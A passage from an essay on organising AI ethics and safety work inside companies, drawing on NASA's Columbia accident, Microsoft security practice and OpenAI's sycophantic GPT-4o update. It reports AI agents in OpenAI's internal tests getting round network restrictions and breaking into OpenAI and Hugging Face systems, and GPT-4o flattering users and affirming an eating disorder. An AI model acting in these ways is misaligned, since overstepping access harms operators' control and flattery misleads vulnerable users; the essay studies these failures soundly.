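| | Failures among 90,000 other callers | Failures among 10,000 callers with the accent | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 450 | 550 | 1% |
| Improvement for other callers | 180 | 550 | 0.73% |
| Improvement for callers with the accent | 450 | 280 | 0.73% |

Each improvement prevents 270 failures, so both score the same on the reliability test. The failure rate for callers with the accent starts at 11 times that of other callers. The first improvement raises this ratio to more than 27, while the second lowers it to below 6. One researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues complained that "people have this obsession with a single metric".

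The pharmacy could instead pass every caller with the accent to a pharmacist. This would prevent up to 55% of the failures while using staff for only 10% of the calls, but the system would then have to sort customers by how they speak. Judging that remedy means weighing wrong doses against unequal treatment and the cost of staff, which is easier for one function than for three offices that each see part of the question.

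But the pharmacy does not need a merger to find the problem. It could add to the specification a maximum failure rate for every sizeable group of callers, and the existing test engineers would then be responsible for measuring it. A merged office without such a rule might see the same 1% and not investigate further.

Concern about bias is not enough to prevent it, as a well-known US health-care model shows. The model was meant to direct extra care to high-risk patients, and it used the cost of their care to estimate how ill they were. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues note that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but failed to see that their choice of measure concealed it.

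### Anthropic's constitution and scaling policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers AI ethics and AI safety together in its constitution but separately in another document. The January 2026 version of the constitution describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have. It covers honesty and avoiding harm to others, as well as not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. When these conflict, Anthropic wants the models to generally put such oversight ahead of their other ethical judgements. Its reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it.

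The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out the severe risks a company tests its strongest models for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. It covers risks such as models helping people make biological weapons or automating AI research, but not gaps in error rates between ordinary users.

The constitution covers both ethics and safety in a model's behaviour, but it doesn't settle who in the company measures what. A model could follow it faithfully in every conversation and still misunderstand some customers 11 times as often as others, because nobody can see a failure rate from inside one conversation. Someone has to compare many users to find the difference, and a document about a model's character can't do that or give a team the power to act on the result.

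### Disagreement inside one office

Critics of combining the two functions say it can bury real disagreements or give one side control of the whole subject. The advocates' own writing gives some grounds for this concern. Kroll and colleagues want AI developers to learn from the whole history of safety science, but they reject questions about risk from hypothetical future inventions, especially when those questions draw attention away from present systems. If they ran a single function, it would probably do little work on loss of control. Vallor and Luger had the opposite worry about the UK taskforce. They thought its technical experts had no training to say whose values and intentions an AI system should follow.

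Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the two fields, but they write that some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values and that bridging should not turn these into "false consensus". They want a vocabulary that separates disputes about facts from conflicts of value. They also concede that confrontation or separate work may be better where bridging would dilute the governance of AI.

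*Bridging the gap*, an article on AI policy, borrows from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, ethics and safety staff could jointly recommend delaying a chatbot, even if ethics staff are concerned that it fails speakers of some languages and safety staff want time to finish their attack tests.

This stops working when their reasons point to different decisions. Suppose the company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run it themselves. Safety staff may object that criminals could strip out the safeguards. Ethics staff may reply that keeping the weights private leaves a few firms in control of a technology that poorer users cannot afford. A joint office has to choose, and the choice may depend on which field its head came from. Prunkl and Whittlestone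 trace much of the divide to a tension between working on problems that are well understood and working on ones that could be extreme. A merger puts both kinds of work in one budget but doesn't remove that tension, and according to the multitask model, whatever is easier to measure then has the advantage.

A joint office can reduce this danger by having each group write down its findings before the head decides, and by keeping the losing opinion on file with the reasons for the decision. The ranking in Anthropic's constitution is also written down with its reasons, so critics who think ethical judgement should outrank human oversight can read it and argue with it. They could not do that if it were an unwritten habit of whoever ran the office.

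Even a well-run joint office only brings ethics and safety staff closer together. If the test engineers and the people who build the pharmacy's phone system report to someone else, many levels of management may still separate those who find the 5.5% from those who can fix it.

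## The case for placing responsibility in product teams

Embedding ethics staff in product teams removes levels of management. A pharmacy, for example, could put someone on its phone team who checks error rates by accent. Companies that favour embedding argue that staff in a separate office see a product too late, know too little about it, and give its builders an excuse to leave ethics to somebody else.

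Suppose the pharmacy's ethics reviewers first see the phone system two weeks before launch. By then the firm has signed a contract with a vendor and trained the system on recordings with few regional accents. The reviewers can ask for a delay or a warning message. An ethics colleague on the product team could have asked for recordings with more regional accents six months earlier. Rahul Gupta, who leads responsible AI in one of Amazon's AI divisions, describes the ideal in Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI*: "Responsibility is baked into the product design from day one."

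Outsiders may also lack some of the knowledge the work requires. Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild* describes how researchers joined Amazon's cloud business in 2020 expecting to apply their methods for making algorithms fair. They found that the definitions and algorithms they knew from research were useful but "only one component" of the work.

The third complaint is that an engineer who notices something odd may say nothing, assuming the ethics office will catch it. Arguments like these accompany reorganisations such as Meta's dispersal of its responsible AI team in 2023 and OpenAI's decision in 2024 to fold safety researchers into its research arm "rather than keep them cloistered", as Holmes put it in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI did so again in 2026.

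### "Everyone's responsibility"

OpenAI took this position in August 2026, after its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left. "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI," a spokesperson said in the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, adding that ethical considerations were "deeply embedded into the model-building process", which several research teams drive.

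Bakalar had told a conference much the same thing: "Ethics is actually everyone's responsibility". But she added, "You shouldn't just come to people like me", which implies that colleagues should still consult ethicists. She also thought that an AI developer should never have only one person as its moral centre. Someone familiar with her role told the Financial Times that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. A company could follow her advice by spreading ethics work across its research teams, or by hiring more ethicists to train those teams and check their work.

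A risk can also have owners when responsibility for it is shared, since different units can hold the four parts of ownership. OpenAI's spokesperson ruled out a single owner for AI ethics as a whole, which is reasonable for such a broad subject, but named nobody who owned any particular risk. A short press statement can't show whether OpenAI has such owners internally.

### Security at Microsoft and bug reports at Facebook

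Software companies have already moved security checks into product teams, and some have measured the results. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how Microsoft spread security work across product development. A product team starts by asking the central security team for an adviser, known as a "security buddy". During design, the team goes through the product component by component to work out what an attacker might want and how to block the attack, a process called threat modelling. Programmers then scan the code for known kinds of flaw and feed the software malformed inputs to see whether it breaks. Engineers take security training every year, and executives get figures on how well teams follow the process. Between two and six months before the software is complete, the central team carries out a Final Security Review.

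Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to go through most of these steps. In an interview that Microsoft published, Michael Howard said it had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000, which Microsoft had built without these steps. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives totals of 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003.

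These figures compare two products, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the new process. Windows Server 2003 came out about three years later, and Microsoft's engineers may have improved for other reasons. Lipner and Howard thought it too early for conclusive claims, but they give a reason to believe that timing mattered. Microsoft's security staff found that attacking the nearly finished product was a poor way to find flaws. If the final attack test found many, they took it as a sign that earlier steps had failed and that the team should go back to those steps as well as fix the flaws.

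Microsoft retained a central security team, but kept it small compared with its engineering staff so that product teams had to solve their own security problems. Lipner and Howard call such a team "critical" to the process, since it writes the rules, trains engineers, supplies the advisers and provides a reviewer from outside the product team.

Facebook saw a sharper contrast between late and early checks with Infer, a program that looks for bugs in code. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, engineers first ran Infer every night on the entire Android app and assigned 20 to 30 of the bugs to the developers they thought best able to fix them. Developers fixed almost none. The engineers then had Infer post comments on each code change during review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the bugs it reported. The rate of false alarms was the same in both cases. Developers explained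 that a nightly report forced them to drop one problem and pick up another, often unrelated to their current work.

Timing probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the nightly runs covered old code, while the comments were usually about bugs the developer had just introduced. But the nightly bugs did have named owners, and assigning owners achieved almost nothing when developers had no point in their routine for dealing with the bugs.

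### The problem of many hands

Spreading responsibility over many teams makes it harder to say who should answer for a harm. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility. It is better to ask whether each official's actions helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted freely and knew what they were doing.

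The problem can also arise inside a single product team. If a pharmacy customer takes the wrong dose, the engineer who chose the recordings, the tester who approved the 1% error rate and the manager who set the launch date can blame one another, as the vendor, hospital and nurse could in the triage case.

Thompson (2014) warns in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything. The commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to blame individuals and partly attributed the failure to a "failure of imagination". Thompson remarks that the lesson is presumably that everyone should be more imaginative. A company that tells all its engineers to think about ethics gives the same kind of advice.

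Thompson's remedy is to appoint overseers who monitor how an organisation works, change it or recommend changes, and take the blame if they neglect this duty. Thompson argues that adding the duty to existing job descriptions is not enough, and that an organisation needs new offices, and so "more hands", but with precisely defined responsibilities. This counts against the cheapest form of embedding, in which a firm closes its ethics office and adds a line about ethics to every engineer's job description.

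### The volunteer's dilemma

The problem of many hands is mostly about who answers for a harm after it happens. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a related problem that arises before the harm, when several people could prevent it and each hopes somebody else will.

Suppose several teams share a customer chatbot that sometimes shows one customer's address to another. Any team could fix the fault in three days. If none does, every team will spend ten days handling complaints. Each team would rather fix the fault than leave it unfixed, but would most like another team to fix it.

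In general, everyone gains b if at least one of n teams acts, and each team that acts pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, sets out the solution in which all teams behave alike, each acting with probability p. A team that acts is sure of b − c. A team that waits gets b only if at least one of the other n − 1 teams acts. Teams are willing to leave the choice to chance only if acting and waiting are worth the same:

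b − c = b·[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)].

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b, so each team waits with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). All n teams wait, and nobody fixes the fault, with probability

(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

For the chatbot, c/b is 3/10, or 0.3:

| Number of teams | Chance that a given team acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% |

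As the number of teams grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards 30%, even though every added team could fix the fault.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that all the teams know about the fault, that one fix is enough, and that fixing it would take each team the same effort and bring each the same benefit. It also assumes that the teams decide at the same moment, without talking, and care only about their own time. Real teams can talk, and Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational solution only when the players can communicate freely.

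Other assumptions make the model too optimistic for many ethical risks. Every team loses ten days to the chatbot's fault because customers complain. If customers never find out, b may be close to zero, and even a single team has no selfish reason to spend three days on a fix. The model also assumes that teams know about the fault, so it doesn't apply to the pharmacy's accent gap unless the engineers know about it.

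### Experiments with volunteers

In experiments, people have usually volunteered more than the model implies. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once for real money, in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100. One volunteer was enough to earn everyone in the group €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% of people in groups of three volunteered, almost exactly as the model implies. In groups of 15, 20% volunteered, where the model implies about 5%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while many groups of three had none.

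Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the model predicts, but that cases where nobody volunteered became rarer, which contradicts it. Campos-Mercade found the same pattern when people had to decide whether to help someone in need. The rise from 9% to 26% in the table is therefore a poor forecast of what ten real teams would do.

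A field experiment is even more encouraging for placing responsibility in product teams. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to rate comments, partly for hate speech. They then offered each team a bonus if at least one member rated a second batch. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Volunteering did fall as teams grew in a further experiment, where the researchers told workers that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the money. People may be less inclined to leave a task to others when they think it matters.

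But the researchers directly asked every worker to do a clearly defined job, whereas nobody asked the pharmacy's engineers to compare accents. Relying on volunteers is also wasteful, since about 150 people in a team of 300 offered to do work that needed only one person.

Meta has tested the effect of assigning code reviews to a named person in its engineering teams. Its engineers often send a code change to a whole team for review, with no individual assigned. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with about 12,500 engineers who did this. For those in the test group, software assigned the review to one person, picked at random from the three most suitable reviewers. Time in review fell by 11.6%, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers rushed.

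This is good evidence that naming a responsible person speeds up routine work. It probably understates the value of naming someone for ethics work. Code at Meta cannot ship until a reviewer accepts it, so its author has a strong reason to chase a slow review, but nobody is waiting in the same way for a missing fairness test.

### A named owner, a required test and an escalation route

Naming an owner solves the simple volunteer's dilemma, because the game has stable outcomes in which exactly one team acts and the rest wait. If everyone knows that the billing team owns the address fault, the other teams will leave it alone, and the billing team does best to fix it because nobody else will. The company doesn't need to threaten the billing team as long as the fix saves that team more time than it takes.

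When the harm falls on outsiders, the company has to give the owner a reason to act, which it can do by requiring a test before release. If the pharmacy forbids a launch until the error rate is below 2% for every sizeable group of callers, the phone team has to fix the accent gap before it can launch. Microsoft's teams had release criteria of this kind. Lipner and Howard give the example of a team that won't ship a new version until outsiders have reported no vulnerabilities in it for a set period. In its *AI Safety Summit* statement, Amazon similarly ties each test of its models to a particular risk and specifies who conducts the test. It also brings in outside experts when the development team lacks the knowledge to assess a risk.

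A required test matters even more when ethics work is embedded in product teams, because engineers must then divide their time between it and the work that companies find easiest to reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model implies that engineers whose promotions depend on shipping features will neglect harms that nobody counts. Microsoft's security work had an advantage because outside researchers report flaws, and each report adds to a public tally. Ethical harms can be harder to count, since a caller who gets the wrong medicine may blame their own pronunciation and never report the error.

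The owner also needs a way to take a problem to someone who can overrule the product team. An embedded tester who finds the 5.5% may report to the manager who promised the launch date. At Microsoft, the security adviser belonged to the central team and told the product's managers whether security work was on track. The compulsory Final Security Review gave top management a picture of how well the software would withstand attack, rather than a simple pass or fail, and managers still had to act on it.

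They had a strong reason to take the process seriously. Howard told eWeek that it was "absolutely mandatory" and that the directive came from Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, who ran the company.

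## The case that authority matters more than structure

People who stress authority over structure argue that organisations neglect a risk when dealing with it would cost revenue, delay a launch or contradict someone in charge. Gates and Ballmer could hold back a Microsoft release until its developers had finished the security work, but a team that can only advise cannot do so, wherever it is in the organisation. If they are right, it matters much less whether ethics and safety staff work apart, together or inside product teams.

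Suppose that closing the accent gap in the pharmacy's phone system would delay the launch by a month and cost the company $1 million. The product manager estimates a 10% chance that, without the fix, a wrong dose will seriously injure a caller. An injury would cost the company $4 million in compensation and lost business, and the caller's family would suffer a further loss worth $20 million. Waiting saves the company an expected 10% × $4 million = $400,000, so a manager who counts only the company's money launches on time. If the manager also counted the family's loss, the expected saving would be $2.4 million, more than the delay would cost.

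The manager's calculation is the same whether the warning comes from an ethics office, a joint office or a colleague. The decision would change if the company faced a possible fine of $8 million, which would raise its expected saving to $1.2 million, or if an ethics team could refuse the launch.

### What ethics staff say

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who looked after ethics at technology companies or had made it a personal mission. All worked, or had worked, at firms with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. The researchers also attended meetings of ethics staff, and at nearly every one, people discussed how hard it was to get any measure of ethics into annual personnel reviews. One interviewee said colleagues' rewards depended on revenue, launches and clicks. Another said ethics "never makes you money" but "can save you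 a lot of money".

Metcalf and colleagues concluded that companies were fitting ethics into their existing way of doing business. They named "market fundamentalism", the belief that a company exists to make money and should drop whatever gets in the way, as one of the commitments that could absorb ethics. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) repeats a blunter phrase from their article, "market success trumps ethics".

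In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 21 of them based in the United States, from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Most described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, and some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a problem. A data scientist who had noticed ethical concerns said, "More senior people are making the decisions".

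Another of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees kept facing the question "Whose job is this?" The researchers found that work was neglected because people were unsure of their roles, which a veto would not have fixed. Their interviews therefore support the case for clearer mandates as well as for authority.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff. Many of the others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Product teams were usually friendly to ethics staff, but launch dates came first, and most ethics staff had no authority to require changes. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that it would lose more money by leaving its products alone than by slowing users down, and he never saw strong enough evidence of this. Reorganisations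 also kept breaking up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on in place of formal power, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it hints that some product managers don't know these teams exist, which is a more basic problem than the teams' lack of authority.

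Ethics staff have a reason to blame their bosses, and none of these researchers measured whether products did less harm where ethics staff had more power. The interviews are also several years old. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers research up to August 2025 and reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research.

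Deng and colleagues found that much had improved, with studies published since 2023 describing more dedicated jobs, more routine fairness testing and some employers who count documentation towards staff performance. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies, old and new, report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Review boards for AI remain rare and often lack clear authority. Companies have thus built much of the structure that Rakova's interviewees lacked, but staff still complain about priorities, as one would expect if authority matters more than structure. Most of the 161 studies rely on interviews, though, and only two include a controlled experiment. Most also concern older predictive systems, so they are weaker evidence about the companies that build chatbots and AI agents.

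*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation with a well-built responsible AI process, including templates, training materials and a governance team that coached colleagues. Product staff mostly ignored it. One developer said she would use the templates only if the organisation made them compulsory. A data scientist, asked about a project's possible harms, immediately replied that there were none. Making the templates compulsory would probably have got them filled in, but it might not have made the data scientist think harder about harms, because staff also saw responsible AI as abstract and remote from their work.

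### What authority consists of

A company can announce that its ethics team has authority without giving it any. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that control over an AI system requires identifiable people with information, power to act, independence and enough time.

The most obvious form of authority is a veto, the power to stop a launch or withdraw a running system without first persuading the people who disagree. If the head of a product can easily reverse a veto, it is only a recommendation. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference, several groups recommended a veto that no other consideration could overrule, available at many levels from individual employees to board members.

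A team also needs a budget that the people it checks cannot cut. Some of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to persuade product teams to fund ethics work, such as relabelling a dataset, from the product teams' own project budgets. A product manager who controls that funding can avoid an unwelcome result by refusing to pay for the test.

Access to information means a standing right to see the model, the test results and user complaints early enough to act on them. A team that has to ask for each file depends on the goodwill of the people it is checking.

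The fourth element is a reporting line outside the product chain, so that the team's boss has no stake in the launch. The Pentagon's test office, for instance, reports to the defence secretary rather than to the officials who buy the weapons. Moving a team, as Google has done with its responsibility staff, gives it more authority only if the new boss is willing to overrule product decisions.

Finally, the company must protect people who object. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's "andon cord", which any worker can pull to stop the production line without being punished. They also propose telling the public whether anyone challenged a decision about AI, but giving the objector's name only to an outside supervisor.

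Each of these powers is weak without the others. The head of emergency medicine in the triage example could switch the model off at any time, but had no measurement that would give them a reason to. A team with money and data but no veto can write an excellent report and still fail to stop the launch.

Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact". To check whether authority is real, they consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. By that measure, a team that objects to 20 launches, changes eight and stops none has more authority than a team that stops one and has no effect on the other 19.

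### The Columbia accident

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. NASA told investigators that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that this claim "did not reflect reality".

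The shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from NASA's safety offices, so the safety staff's jobs depended on the programme they were checking. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles, for the centre, the programme and headquarters, and so had to independently assess their own activities. Programme managers refused engineers' requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The safety staff at the relevant meetings were largely silent.

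For 17 years after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA reorganised its safety offices without giving them the authority that outside reviewers kept recommending. A presidential commission asked in 1986 for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created a headquarters office, but its head did not get that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still relied on the programmes for money. Government auditors reported the same weakness in 1990. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety function one of "three keys" to every launch, so that it could stop any launch.

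The board's remedy was mostly about power and money. It asked NASA to set up an independent technical authority, funded from headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, decide what counted as an anomaly and have sole power to grant waivers, which let a shuttle fly without meeting a technical requirement. Waivers had become routine, and NASA had granted them for 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards it listed as able to destroy a shuttle and its crew. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted a board member, Stephen Turcotte, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff.

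The board had seen such arrangements work elsewhere. The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme keeps technical authority and its funding away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and by then had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks US Air Force launches, reported a failure rate of 2.9% for those launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Neither example isolates the effect of independence, since the Navy also trains its staff intensively and the Air Force and commercial rockets may have differed in other ways.

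NASA's results after the accident were mixed. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged the agency had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to satisfy before flying again. The next shuttle flew in July 2005 and shed a large piece of foam from a different part of the tank.

The NASA case shows that schedules and budget cuts can silence a safety office even without a profit motive. But NASA's safety staff were dealing with a physical danger to a known crew. Ethics staff at an AI company often have to show first that a harm exists, which a veto does not help them do.

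### What a veto cannot do

A team cannot veto a risk that nobody has told it to look for. The Columbia accident supports this objection as well as the case for authority. The board found that the office in charge of bringing the shuttle's parts together was not continuously responsible for foam. Sometimes the office for the orbiter (the part that carries the crew) dealt with it, sometimes the fuel tank office did, and sometimes nobody recorded the foam loss as an anomaly. The board therefore also asked for a structural change, an integration office that covered every part of the shuttle.

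A similar gap in understanding appeared at OpenAI in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how AI agents in the company's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, they did not know why they should use whatever power they had to stop the agents.

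Defenders of the authority view can reply that power affects what people look for. Years of schedule pressure helped lead NASA's managers to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and an independent authority with the right to define anomalies might have classified them differently. That is plausible, but people who can decide what to look for are setting their own mandate, so anyone who counts this right as authority has accepted that mandates matter.

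Independence can also reduce a team's access. One of Ali's interviewees very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead. Engineers may share less with a colleague who can cancel their launch. Suppose a friendly adviser learns of 90% of a product's problems and gets 30% of those fixed, or 27% of the total. Suppose also that an inspector with a veto gets 80% of reported problems fixed. The inspector gets more fixed overall only if engineers reveal more than about a third of the problems.

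NASA's system safety engineers were so cut off from mainstream engineering that they had little effect on design. But at the Kennedy Space Center, quality staff worked inside the division that prepared the shuttles, and the board feared they would become too "familiar" with the programmes they oversaw. The Navy's reactor programme keeps its independent staff informed by making them responsible for the technical requirements and regularly sending key headquarters staff to work in the field. An AI company could copy part of this by giving its ethics team automatic access to test data and complaints, so that engineers don't have to volunteer them.

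### Telling authority from structure

A company that logged every problem its staff reported could compare the explanations. For each problem it would note whether one team's mandate covered it, whether the fix was cheap or costly, and whether anyone fixed it. The percentages below are invented to show the two extreme patterns:

| Reported problem | Share fixed if only authority matters | Share fixed if only mandates matter |
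|---|---|---|
| Inside one team's mandate, cheap to fix | 90% | 90% |
| Inside one team's mandate, costly to fix | 30% | 90% |
| Between mandates, cheap to fix | 90% | 30% |
| Between mandates, costly to fix | 30% | 30% |

The two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. If companies ignore problems that are expensive to fix but clearly belong to somebody, the team responsible lacks power. If they ignore problems that are cheap to fix but belong to nobody, better mandates or a single office would help. The log should also give the date of each report, because advocates of embedding would expect a problem to be cheaper to fix when someone on the product team spots it early.

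A reorganisation can test whether authority matters more than structure if the company changes only one at a time. Suppose it moves an ethics team to a new division with the same powers, and the share of costly problems that get fixed stays at 30%. A year later it gives the team a veto without moving it, and the share rises to 60%. That would be good evidence that authority matters more. Companies seldom make these changes separately, and outsiders seldom see records of which problems get fixed.

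Even a perfect log of concerns would favour the authority explanation, because it leaves out problems that nobody noticed. Interviews have the same bias, since ethics staff can describe warnings their managers ignored but not harms they missed themselves. Harms that journalists, regulators or users discover are a fairer test, because investigators can ask who inside the organisation already knew. If somebody usually knew and a manager overruled them, the main problem is authority. If usually nobody had looked, the organisation needs to decide who is responsible for looking before it gives anyone a veto.

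## Whether separate mandates leave harms to users unowned

Four recent cases at AI companies make something like that test possible, because the public record shows part of what people inside knew. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, then explained how it had missed the problem. The same month it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's rules let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make probably millions of sexualised images of real people.

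These four cases can show which of the four parts of ownership failed and whether dividing ethics from safety was the reason. We can't use them to estimate how often risks go unowned, since all four come from large developers and three are well known because they embarrassed a company.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering people, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Bloomberg reported an exchange, repeated in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. About 500 million people a week were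 using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

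A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user wants to put their savings into a doubtful business. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Three planned changes each move 7% of the total weight from the main signal to user ratings:

| Weight on the main signal | Score of the candid answer | Score of the flattering answer |
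|---|---|---|
| 80% (before the update) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 73% (any one change) | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 59% (all three changes) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Engineers who test the changes one at a time will see the candid answer win every time. Only the combined update favours flattery.

OpenAI ran automated tests of the combined model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and experienced staff spent time talking to it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users and on severe risks such as bioweapons. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

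None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy. The company had researchers studying emotional reliance, where people come to depend on a chatbot for support, but their work was not part of the release process. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody told the human testers to look for it. Some testers still reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it because users in the A/B test liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

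The A/B test was a poor check because it shared a bias with the training. It counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had just begun to reward, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well on it. Landau's argument for backups doesn't apply here because it assumes that two checks fail independently.

OpenAI had people looking at the risk of sycophancy, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, but nobody measured it before release. The company had the power to stop the model and used it quickly once users complained. By Sunday 27 April staff could see the problem, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But the testers who had sensed the fault before launch could only advise. The company accepted the blame collectively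 and named no responsible office.

OpenAI separated safety risks, for which formal tests could block a launch, from general model behaviour, whose review it described as "less robust and formalized". This division did not exactly match the one between ethics and safety. A chatbot encouraging a lonely user in a bad decision involves neither malicious use nor bioweapons, so the case fell under the less formal review. A single head of both areas might have made the emotional reliance research a release test sooner, but a merged office with the same blocking tests would have approved the same model. OpenAI also said that it had only recently seen so many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which suggests that its priorities had not kept up with how people used the product.

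Most public information about the decision comes from OpenAI, which had a reason to describe it as an honest oversight. Still, its account includes details that embarrass the company, such as the overruled testers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* is more critical, contrasting the missing test with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" and concluding that the company released the update prematurely.

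Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination and problems with personality or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned a trial phase in which volunteers could give feedback before general release.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a typical week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% meant about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000. The groups may overlap, and the figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release safety tests, about six months after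 the GPT-4o episode exposed the gap.

Court cases may reveal more. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* summarises a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him links to expert help but also encouraged him and coached him in how to end his life. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Adam died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update cannot have caused his death, but the suit concerns the same kind of risk.

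### Persuasion and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

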